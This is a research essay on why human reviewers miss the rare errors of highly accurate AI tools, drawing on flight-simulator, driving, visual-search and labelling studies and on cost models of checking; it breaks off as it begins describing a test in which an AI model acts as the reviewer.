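Much of the evidence on single surprises comes from flight simulators. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 studies in which something unexpected happened during a realistic simulated flight, such as an aircraft being on the runway or a warning light coming on. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) gives further results from largely the same studies. The pilots missed 32 percent of the events, though all were clearly visible to a pilot who expected them and looked in the right place.

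| First condition | Missed | Second condition | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unexpected event | 48% | Later unexpected events | 29% |
| First event outside the window | 50% | Later events outside the window | 23% |
| First event in the cockpit | 41% | Later events in the cockpit | 41% |
| First event outside, with a "highway" display | 55% | First event outside, without it | 33% |
| Wrong instruction sent as text | 69% | Wrong instruction given by voice | 33% |

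Pilots missed more first events than later ones, but only when the events happened outside the window. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots know from real flying that changes are more likely on the instrument panel than on the runway, so even the first event in the cockpit surprised them less.

The "highway" display also complicates the comparison, because more of the studies of first events used it. It shows the planned route as a path through the air on the instrument panel, which keeps the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. But the display probably explains only part of the difference, since pilots without it missed 33 percent of first events outside the window and 22 percent of all such events.

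Wickens and colleagues used these results to test a computer model that predicts where pilots look, based on how conspicuous each part of the view is, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely an event is and how much it matters. An event counts as missed if the simulated eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers set the expected frequency of events to 0 for a first surprise and 0.2 for a later event. The actual difference in misses between the two was 2.7 times as large as the model predicted.

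They suggest that the highway displays may have inflated the difference, or that a first failure may differ in kind from one that is merely unlikely. The second possibility matters for AI that is more than 99 percent accurate because both of the rules used earlier to extend a trend from 95 to 99.9 percent assumed that catch rates change smoothly. If people behave differently towards a system they have never seen fail, the catch rate could drop sharply at some point, and experiments with less reliable aids would not show this.

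Most of these surprises were not mistakes in anyone's output, so they are an imperfect guide to checking AI. Four of the studies included a much closer match, which was an error in a clearance, an air traffic controller's instruction to a pilot on where to taxi or how high to fly. Pilots who only read the clearance missed more than twice as many errors as those who only heard it, although the figure for voice comes from 18 pilots in one study. Pilots who both read and heard it missed 38 percent of the errors.

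When pilots only read the clearance, they missed 85 percent of the errors that were feasible but inappropriate, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, and 54 percent of the impossible ones, such as an instruction to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's own. A person who checks text from an AI that is nearly always right is in a comparable position, and might well overlook even an error that makes no sense. However, many of the simulations had only one pilot, and Hooey and colleagues expect a crew of two to miss fewer errors.

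### Drivers who were looking at the obstacle

Some experiments have used real cars. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle that the driver had to deal with. Ljung Aust (2020), a researcher at Volvo Cars, reported in the presentation *How do we know the driver is in the loop* that 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed.

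*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examines the complete drives of 54 people from the same experiments. More surprisingly, many of these drivers were looking at the object when they crashed. The researchers had told them that they were responsible for supervising the car and had explained the limits of the automation. Drivers who looked away also received reminders to pay attention.

These drivers saw the obstacle but did not act in time, probably because they expected the car to handle it. The clerk could likewise read a wrong account code and approve it, assuming the AI must have had a reason. Eye tracking or a record of which invoices the clerk opened would then make the checking look thorough.

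In a related experiment, an alert told drivers to take over before the same event, and nobody crashed. People can evidently respond well when alerted that they need to. A reviewer of AI output usually gets no such alert, because a tool that could reliably detect its own errors could correct most of them.

### How much the vigilance decrement explains

People also get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps after about half an hour.

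Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, distinguish this declining ability to pick out signals from complacency, in which people make less effort because the system does not seem to need it. They add a third possible cause, mind wandering, or thoughts unrelated to the task, which takes up 24 to 60 percent of people's time, depending on the study. In one experiment they describe, pilots in a simulator were more likely to think about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation when they had no tasks to do with the system. Ideally, they would have used that time to plan the rest of the flight.

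The vigilance decrement is a good explanation for Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people missed late failures more often than early ones. It may also explain some of the decline in Bailey and Scerbo's studies. Experiments on partly automated driving support this explanation, since drivers' detection of signals fell faster over time with the automation on than when they drove by hand.

A loss of alertness over time cannot explain most of the other results. Pilots missed later events less often than first ones, and a loss of alertness would tend to produce the reverse. In Bowden and colleagues' 2023 experiment, participants caught the failure more often merely because they expected the automation to be less reliable at that moment. The drivers who crashed were looking straight at the obstacle. The complacency in the 1993 experiment disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only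 task.

People's expectations of the automation and their other tasks seem to matter at least as much as how long they had been watching. An employer who blames the vigilance decrement for missed errors would give the clerk more breaks and shorter shifts, which may well help. But if the clerk misses errors because the AI has been right 2,000 times in a row, a rested clerk will probably miss them too.

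### Differences between these experiments and real work

When the automation fails in one of these experiments, the participant usually hasn't seen it fail before. People who use an AI tool for months will see it fail now and then, and the pilots' results suggest that this should raise their catch rate. The benefit depends on how often they notice an error or hear about one. At 99.9 percent accuracy and a catch rate of 34 percent, the clerk would notice about one error per 3,000 invoices. Several weeks could pass between noticed errors, and each might be almost as surprising as the first.

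The catch rates in these experiments are probably too high because the experiments were short. Trust rose and monitoring worsened as people gained experience, and the longest experiment lasted only a few sessions. No one has shown how far monitoring declines over months of work. It might level off after a few days or worsen until the clerk approves proposals without reading them.

Participants also know that they are in an experiment, and many will suspect that something is going to happen, which a clerk on an ordinary workday would not. Hooey and colleagues treat the 19-point difference between first and later events as a sign of how much forewarning can help. Laboratory participants may have some of that advantage from the start, even when the experimenters say nothing about a failure. If so, real catch rates would again be lower than the measured ones.

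Most participants outside the aviation studies were not professionals at the task. An experienced clerk knows what a wrong account code looks like and may be held responsible for it later, so professionals could catch a larger share of errors than students. Even so, the trained pilots missed about a third of events that they could plainly have seen.

Real catch rates could also be higher when the work is slower. A car reaches an obstacle within seconds, and two aircraft on converging paths leave little time to intervene. An invoice stays on the screen until the clerk has dealt with it, so the clerk has time to open the original document or ask a colleague. The extra time helps only if something prompts the clerk to check the invoice that contains the error.

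These influences work in opposite directions, and none of the experiments measures their relative size, so 34 percent is not a sound estimate of the share of AI errors a clerk will catch. The experiments do show that people often miss a single clear failure after less than an hour of faultless automation, even when their job is to watch for it. A claim that reviewers will catch nearly all of an AI tool's rare errors needs evidence from the actual work.

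All of these experiments involved watching displays, flying or driving. A research design from May 2026 would test a task more like the clerk's, detecting phishing emails with help from an AI. It would vary the streaks of correct AI output that 200 participants see, to find out whether long streaks make them worse at spotting the AI's eventual mistake. The researchers expect this because people may switch from careful analysis to quick judgement. There are no results yet, and even a clear result would not show whether people miss the mistake because a streak has made them trust the AI or because of the low-prevalence effect, which occurs even without automation.

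## Why people miss rare targets when they search

Visual search experiments can separate the effect of rarity from the effect of trust in automation, because participants usually have no automated aid. They look through pictures for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, and report whether one is there. Experimenters can vary how often targets appear and count how many of them participants miss.

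### Rare and common targets in the same session

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

The researchers also mixed targets that appeared in 44, 10 and 1 percent of pictures, and people missed 11, 25 and 52 percent of them respectively. Tiredness cannot easily explain this result, because a tired person should miss common targets too. A habit of answering "absent" cannot easily explain it either, because if no picture held more than one target, over half of the pictures contained something to find.

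People who rarely see a target also get less practice at recognising it, so Wolfe and colleagues compared people who had seen similar numbers of targets. They missed 41 percent of the 40 targets in 4,000 pictures at 1 percent prevalence, but 11 percent of the 34 targets in the first 100 pictures at 34 percent prevalence. Lack of practice therefore explains little of the effect. The vigilance decrement could have contributed to the difference, since 4,000 pictures take much longer to search than 100, but the experiment with mixed targets does not have that problem.

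Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar comparison that used the same guns and knives at both levels of prevalence. Untrained observers missed about 20 percent of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training does not remove the effect.

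### A stricter criterion

People miss rare targets partly because they want more evidence before they report something rare. This is the right approach for someone who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If approving a wrong invoice and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the best criterion for the clerk from the earlier example, whose sensitivity is 2, is 1 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2, where p is the AI's error rate per invoice. An invoice at that point on the scale is as likely to be wrong as right.

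| Error rate per invoice | Criterion that gives the fewest wrong decisions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.7% |

At an error rate of 1 percent, this clerk would approve about 90 of the 100 wrong invoices in a season and reject about 5 of the correct ones. Those 95 or so wrong decisions are only slightly fewer than the 100 the clerk would make by approving every invoice unread. With a criterion of 1, the clerk would catch far more errors but would also reject about 1,570 correct invoices, as the earlier table shows.

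The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1 percent error rate is 1 again. An employer who wants a high catch rate for rare errors therefore has to make clear that many false alarms are acceptable.

Real searchers do become stricter. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had people look for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects. Ten of the participants did the task in the ordinary way, with no chance to change an answer. Their misses and false alarms imply the following values on the clerk's scale:

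| Prevalence | Targets missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Sensitivity was the same at every level of target prevalence, and the change in criterion accounts for the whole increase in misses. The sensitivity estimates probably match this closely partly by chance, because the ten people made only about 17 false alarms in total, and a few more or fewer would have changed the estimates.

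Much larger collections of data show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence than at medium prevalence, which is a very large effect. Sensitivity showed no reliable difference. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

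### Giving up the search sooner

A person who has not found a target must decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people stop sooner when targets are rare, because each correct "absent" answer leads them to search for a little less time and each mistake leads them to search for longer. Mistakes are less frequent when targets are rare, so people can give many correct "absent" answers in a row, and their searches get shorter until they stop before they would normally have found a target.

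According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects as targets become rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many misses of rare targets happen because the person never looked at the target. More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are also ones they never looked at.

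A clerk with a strict criterion would notice that an account code looks odd and approve the invoice anyway, while a clerk who gives up early would approve it before reaching the line that shows the code is wrong. More time per invoice might help the second clerk but would probably do little for the first.

Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism contributes. A grant summary on Grantome refers to several studies in which a stricter criterion could not explain the entire effect. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) argues that early quitting does not explain the effect when the display keeps changing during the search. The experiment with mixed targets is also difficult to explain by early quitting alone, because someone who stops too soon should miss common and rare targets about equally often, unless they look for the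 common ones first.

The same objection applies to mind wandering, which *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the main cause. The study's 60 participants searched for targets at either 10 or 50 percent prevalence. Mind wandering cannot by itself explain why people miss 52 percent of one kind of target and 11 percent of another in the same session, though it may well explain why they miss more in a dull session than in a busy one.

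### Mistakes that people notice a moment too late

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that in many of the misses, people saw the target but pressed the wrong key. Someone who has pressed "absent" 50 times in a row may press it again out of habit and realise a moment later that there was a hammer in the picture. To test this, they let the other ten participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial. All 20 participants saw 200 pictures at 50 percent prevalence, 200 at 10 percent and 1,000 at 2 percent, and none received feedback.

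| Prevalence | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2 percent prevalence, people who could correct their responses fixed well over half of their misses. Those who couldn't responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before it, which suggests that they also noticed some of their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence does not affect accuracy when people can correct themselves.

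The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent after corrections, and with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. The targets were also easy to recognise, so people could usually tell at a glance that they had made a mistake.

Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage. Letting people correct themselves did not eliminate the prevalence effect in these images. People can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed, and a gun seen edge-on behind a laptop is much harder to identify than a hammer among toys.

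Slowing people down does not seem to solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one worked. Inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

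An "undo" button would still be useful to a clerk who approves an invoice every few seconds. It would let the clerk reverse accidental clicks, but it wouldn't help with wrong account codes that looked right.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, because their own participants took less than 3 seconds per picture. They cite a 2003 laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. The evidence from medicine is mixed. People who spend a minute on each AI output may be less prone to the effect than people who spend a few seconds.

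### Items in fewer than 0.15 percent of bags

Few laboratories can study targets much rarer than 1 percent, because each participant would see hardly any. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Each bag moves across the screen, and the player taps on any forbidden item or lets the bag pass, according to *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*, a later study that used the game.

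The game contained 78 forbidden items, and its developer gave the researchers data on millions of searches. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the items each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of bags. Players spotted these items 27 percent of the time when they appeared, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags.

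These are among the few data on prevalence well below 1 percent, and their range includes 0.15 percent, the error rate of an AI that is right 99.85 percent of the time. Even an item in one bag in a thousand would appear 1,000 times in a million bags, so the low detection rate is not due to chance.

Mitroff and Biggs found that a logarithmic curve described the relationship between how often an item appeared and how often players spotted it. The adjusted R² was 0.92, meaning the curve accounted for about 92 percent of the differences in detection between items. The Airport Scanner data are therefore evidence against the straight line and for the rule in the earlier table, in which the catch rate falls by the same amount each time errors become rarer by the same factor.

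Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, found that the criterion shifted roughly linearly with prevalence, by 0.054 of a standard deviation per percentage point. At that rate, lowering prevalence from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would barely move the criterion, because the change is less than one percentage point. But most of the studies they combined used a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, and few went below 1 percent, so their results provide little evidence about the range where the two rules differ most.

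The items in the game differed in appearance as well as in frequency, and some of the rarest may also have been the hardest to recognise. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because detection followed frequency so closely. Missing a stick of dynamite in a phone game also has little consequence for the player, so airport staff might do better.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to AI output is that only particular items were rare in the game. In the later study, about half of the bags contained something forbidden, so players often found targets, while a clerk who checks an AI that is 99.9 percent accurate finds almost nothing. Airport Scanner shows how well people catch one rare kind of target among many others, and the catch rate could be lower still when every kind is rare.

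### Where the logarithmic curve breaks down

The catch rate cannot follow a logarithmic curve all the way to zero prevalence. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment with mixed targets, people found 75 percent of the targets at 10 percent prevalence and 48 percent at 1 percent prevalence. If the catch rate fell by another 27 points each time targets became ten times rarer, it would be 21 percent at 0.1 percent prevalence, zero at about one in 6,000, and negative below that, which is impossible.

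An S-shaped curve avoids this problem. Instead of subtracting the same number of points, it divides the odds of finding a target by the same factor at each step. Both curves below pass exactly through the results at 10 and 1 percent:

| Prevalence | Catch rate on a logarithmic curve | Catch rate on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 22% |
| 0.01% | −6% | 8% |

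The curves hardly differ at 0.1 percent, so a good logarithmic fit down to about that level doesn't show what happens at lower rates. The catch rate might also level off, because some errors are so glaring that anyone who looks at the page will notice them, however rare they are. The minimum catch rate would then be the share of errors that are this glaring multiplied by the share of pages that people look at. Nobody can calculate that minimum from experiments on luggage.

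### Attacks in an inbox

Sorting email is closer to the clerk's job than searching X-rays. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants do simulated clerical work with messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1, 5 or 20 percent) were cyberattacks.

Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when their prevalence was 1 percent than when it was higher, and accuracy again fell along a logarithmic curve. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". As automated filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that get through.

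The experiment shows that the effect is not confined to pictures, which makes it one of the more relevant results for AI output. However, its lowest attack rate was still 1 percent, and a participant who saw three attacks could only have a catch rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. It also tested only three attack rates, which is very few for establishing the shape of a curve.

### Labelling blood cells for AI

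People who label data for training AI often look for rare cases such as fraud or disease. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants picked out cancerous "blast" cells from other white blood cells. About a third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these. The researchers set the share of blast cells among the feedback images at either 20 or 50 percent, but kept it at 20 percent among the images to be labelled.

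When 20 percent of the feedback images showed blast cells, individual participants missed around 35 to 40 percent of the blast cells. When 50 percent did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The images to be labelled were the same in both cases, so participants were basing their criterion for calling a cell a blast partly on the prevalence they saw in the feedback.

Epping and colleagues also asked some participants to estimate the probability that a cell was a blast cell instead of answering yes or no. When groups of nine people decided by majority vote on yes-or-no answers, they missed 28 percent of the blast cells. When the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and corrected them using the images with known answers, the group missed only about 9 percent, with about 3 percent false alarms. The participants had probably noticed something unusual in many of the missed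 cells but were not sure enough to say yes, since the correction could hardly have identified so many more cells otherwise.

A reanalysis of an earlier experiment shows why adding more reviewers may not help. Students who knew that 10 percent of the cells were blast cells missed 51.1 percent of them, and the majority verdict of seven students had an even higher miss rate. A majority vote makes the more common response even more common. If three people each miss 51.1 percent of targets independently, their majority verdict will miss 51.6 percent.

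The same three people would catch more targets, about 87 percent, if one objection were enough to stop an item and their misses were independent. They would also stop more correct items. In practice, their misses would probably overlap because the same low prevalence would affect all three, so the gain would be smaller.

No condition in either experiment had a prevalence below 10 percent. The results are useful evidence about how expectations change people's decisions, but they can't show how often people would miss errors that occur in 1 percent of cases or fewer.

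### How reviewers learn that errors are rare

Feedback makes the low-prevalence effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that "absent" was the correct answer. In the road-hazard and face-matching studies they describe, the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

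Without feedback, people may even shift in the opposite direction. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories one at a time, they included more doubtful items in a category as its members became rarer, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A clerk who hardly ever sees a wrong account code might likewise start to object to codes that are merely unusual, which would raise the false override rate.

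Reviewers of AI output rarely get such feedback, so laboratory experiments that give it constantly may overestimate how many errors reviewers miss. But people can also be told that errors are rare. The students who missed 51.1 percent of the blast cells were told how common the cells were but received no feedback during the main part of the experiment. A reviewer may hear something similar from a vendor who claims its product is 99.9 percent accurate, or from a colleague who has used it for months without finding a mistake.

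### Errors that could take any form

A player of Airport Scanner knows what a gun looks like, but errors in AI output take many forms, such as a wrong date, an invented reference, a missing condition or a number copied from the wrong row. Searchers do worse when they have only a loose description of what to look for. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything that belonged to certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9 percent of the specific objects and 23 percent of the category targets. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, people missed 5 percent of the specific objects and 37.5 percent of the category targets.

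The experiment had only about a dozen participants, but it suggests that rarity does more harm when people don't know exactly what they are looking for. Someone checking a report for any mistake has an even vaguer target than someone searching for a category of objects. Because the target is so vague, the choice of test errors also matters. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), inserting known targets with feedback helped people find real ones only if the real targets shared features with the inserted ones. Practice on wrong account codes might therefore not help a clerk spot duplicates.

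An AI's error rate also combines many kinds of error, each rarer than the total. Mitroff and Biggs make this point about breast cancer screening, where about 0.5 percent of cases are cancers but one sign of cancer, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent. If an AI is wrong on 1 percent of invoices and its errors fall equally into 20 kinds, each kind affects 0.05 percent of invoices. A clerk who looks for each kind separately may miss them as often as Airport Scanner players missed the rarest items. If the clerk instead notices anything that looks out of place, the overall 1 percent rate may better predict how often they miss errors. The search experiments don't show which way reviewers search.

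Checking AI output also differs from search because the evidence may not be on the screen. An X-ray of a bag with a knife in it shows the knife, though perhaps not clearly. An AI summary that leaves out a contract clause looks complete unless the reader opens the contract. A strict criterion makes people miss many more errors when the errors are this hard to recognise. At a 1 percent error rate, the clerk who makes as few wrong decisions as possible catches about 49 percent of errors if sensitivity is 3, 10 percent if it is 2, and almost none if it is 1.

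The experiments therefore give good reason to expect people to catch a smaller share of AI errors as those errors become rarer, but they don't show what that share would be. Even among search tasks, the figures vary widely. At 1 percent prevalence, people found 48 percent of the targets in one of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments and 70 percent in another. Airport Scanner players found 92 percent of items that appeared at rates slightly above 1 percent or higher. The participants searched without seeing an AI's answer, so any tendency to accept that answer would add to the effect of rarity.

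## How much people check as errors become rarer, and the errors that result

In the search experiments, people had to give an answer for every picture, but a clerk with a long queue of invoices can approve some without looking. The more accurate the AI is, the less the clerk gains by looking.

### When a check pays

A check costs time, and it helps only if the output is wrong and the check reveals the error. It is worth making when

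p × (chance that the check finds the error) × (cost of a missed error) > cost of the check,

where p is the AI's error rate. Suppose that comparing a proposed account with the original invoice takes $2 of the clerk's time and finds 80 percent of wrong accounts, and that each wrong account that gets through costs the firm $500. Checking an invoice that is wrong then saves $400 on average. Since $2 is 0.5 percent of $400, checking pays when the AI is wrong on more than 0.5 percent of invoices and loses money when it is wrong on fewer.

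Now suppose that a new version of the AI lowers the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4 percent per invoice, and that the clerk follows this rule. For 10,000 invoices, the results are:

| Error rate and what the clerk does | Errors that escape | Cost of checking | Cost of escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, checks every invoice | 12 of 60 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| 0.4%, checks none | 40 of 40 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
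| 0.4%, checks every invoice | 8 of 40 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |

After the improvement, escaped errors rise from 0.12 to 0.4 percent of invoices, and the catch rate falls from 80 percent to zero. The firm is still $6,000 better off, but would lose $4,000 of that if the clerk kept checking. An improvement in the AI can never raise the total cost if the reviewer follows the rule, because carrying on as before would already cost less than it used to. But more errors can escape, and in this example the number stays above its old level until the AI's error rate falls below 0.12 percent.

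Factories have used a similar rule for decades. According to Baudin (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 that a firm should inspect all incoming parts if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. With the clerk's costs, Deming's threshold would be 0.4 percent. The clerk's threshold is a little higher because the check misses a fifth of the errors.

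Deming's rule assumes, as Papadakis explains, that the manufacturer continuously monitors the process with control charts, which plot results over time and show when the process has drifted. A clerk who has stopped checking invoices has no such record, and the vendor may update the AI at any time. Someone would have to keep checking a sample to find out whether the error rate had risen back above 0.5 percent.

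### Bias or a reasonable choice

To judge whether the clerk is complacent, we first have to work out how much checking the situation requires. At an error rate of 0.4 percent and the costs above, the clerk needs to check only enough to notice if the rate changes. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's (2000) objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

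*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. The best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the clerk's rule calls for less checking as the error rate falls. The right amount of monitoring evidently depends a good deal on which losses a model counts. Applied to earlier data, the sampling model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had used their attention inefficiently. They became more efficient over time, though, which does not fit the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

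Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a preliminary study with eight participants, who were content to confirm an AI agent's steps less often when its accuracy was high. Schuler's participants behaved similarly, adjusting their checking towards the best overall score.

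A decision that is reasonable for the reviewer may still be bad for the employer. The clerk does all the work of checking but may bear only a small part of the cost of an error, which may fall on another department or a supplier months later. If a missed error matters to the clerk as much as losing $50, checking is worth the clerk's effort only when the error rate is above 5 percent. For the firm, checking is worthwhile above 0.5 percent. At error rates between the two, it is reasonable for the clerk not to check, but the firm loses money as a result.

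Paying the clerk more for accurate work does not easily close the gap. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose, for example, that the firm pays the clerk a bonus for each invoice that turns out to be right. Checking raises the clerk's chance of the bonus by 80 percent of the error rate, so for checking to be worth $2 of effort, the bonus would have to be $250 per invoice at an error rate of 1 percent and $2,500 at 0.1 percent. The firm would pay it on almost every invoice, including those the clerk never checked.

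A reward for each confirmed catch would be much cheaper. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, paying $2,500 per catch comes to about $2 per invoice, although the clerk's income would depend on luck in finding around eight errors a season. At that error rate, checking is worth $2 per invoice to the firm only if a missed error costs it more than $2,500.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the effect of AI quality on effort in a field experiment with 181 recruiters and 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that they also spent less time on each résumé and did not improve with practice. The worse AI was 75 percent accurate, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about AI that is more than 99 percent accurate. It does show that the loss of effort can outweigh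 the gain from better advice. Putting in less effort could have been reasonable for recruiters who would never have to work with the people they chose.

The rule cannot explain every missed error. The drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it had far more to lose from a crash than from the effort of braking, and many of Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed rare targets in pictures they were already searching. The effort of checking better explains why people stop opening the original invoice than why they miss an error when the evidence is in front of them.

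### How long to look

The clerk either checked fully or not at all, but reviewers can also skim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search whose length the worker chooses. Lijo argues that a figure for time saved means little without a count of the errors that got through.

In the model, each AI draft contains at most one error that matters. The time needed to find that error is random and averages 5 minutes in Lijo's example, so a worker who looks for 5 minutes finds it 63 percent of the time, and one who looks for 10 minutes finds it 86 percent of the time. Repairing the error once found takes 10 minutes, while an error the worker misses leads to 600 minutes of lost time later, so finding an error saves 590 minutes.

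The worker keeps looking as long as another minute is likely to save more than a minute. Each minute finds roughly a fifth of the errors still hidden, so this point comes when the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to 5 divided by 590, or about 0.85 percent. It is the same for a good AI and a bad one, because the worker simply takes longer to get there with the bad one. If the AI's error rate is below 0.85 percent to begin with, the worker does not check at all. Lijo's formulas give these results for a worker who knows the error rate:

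| Error rate per draft | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Reducing the AI's error rate from 10 to 1 percent saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't change the number of errors that get through. Quality improves only once the error rate is below the threshold.

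The catch rates in the table give a third way to extend the experimental findings, besides the straight line and the logarithmic curve. Between 70 and 95 percent accuracy, the range that most experiments have covered, the catch rate falls only from 97 to 83 percent. It then collapses between 95 and 99 percent. Results from the usual range alone would give no sign of this collapse, even though the worker follows the same rule throughout.

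The error rate below which checking collapses depends on the stakes. If a missed error meant a loss of 6,000 minutes, the threshold would be about 0.08 percent, and the worker would still catch about 92 percent of errors at an error rate of 1 percent. If it meant a loss of 60 minutes, the threshold would be 10 percent. Laboratory participants usually have little to lose from a wrong answer, so some may stop checking an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, while a professional with a licence at risk would keep checking one that is right 99 percent of the time. On this account, comparing experiments by the aid's accuracy alone could be quite misleading.

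The rate of escaped errors stays exactly constant under Lijo's assumptions but can change under others. If the worker stops looking after finding one error, the rate rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60 percent when the AI's error rate is 30 percent to 0.84 percent when it is 2 percent. The rate also changes under other assumptions about how the chance of finding an error grows with time. The model leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that the worker's ability to spot an error does not depend on how rare errors are, which the search experiments give good reason to doubt.

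Lijo also calculates the loss from trusting the AI too much. If the true error rate is above 8.5 percent and the worker believes it is ten times lower, the worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Counting the later losses from those errors, the worker loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall. A worker who instead believes the AI is ten times worse than it is loses about 7 minutes. Trusting the AI too much does less damage when errors are rare relative to the stakes. At a true error rate of 2 percent, a worker who underestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 2.5 minutes. Below 0.85 percent, the worker loses nothing, because checking isn't worthwhile anyway.

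### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model with AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures from company filings. Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the original filings one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines is worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error.

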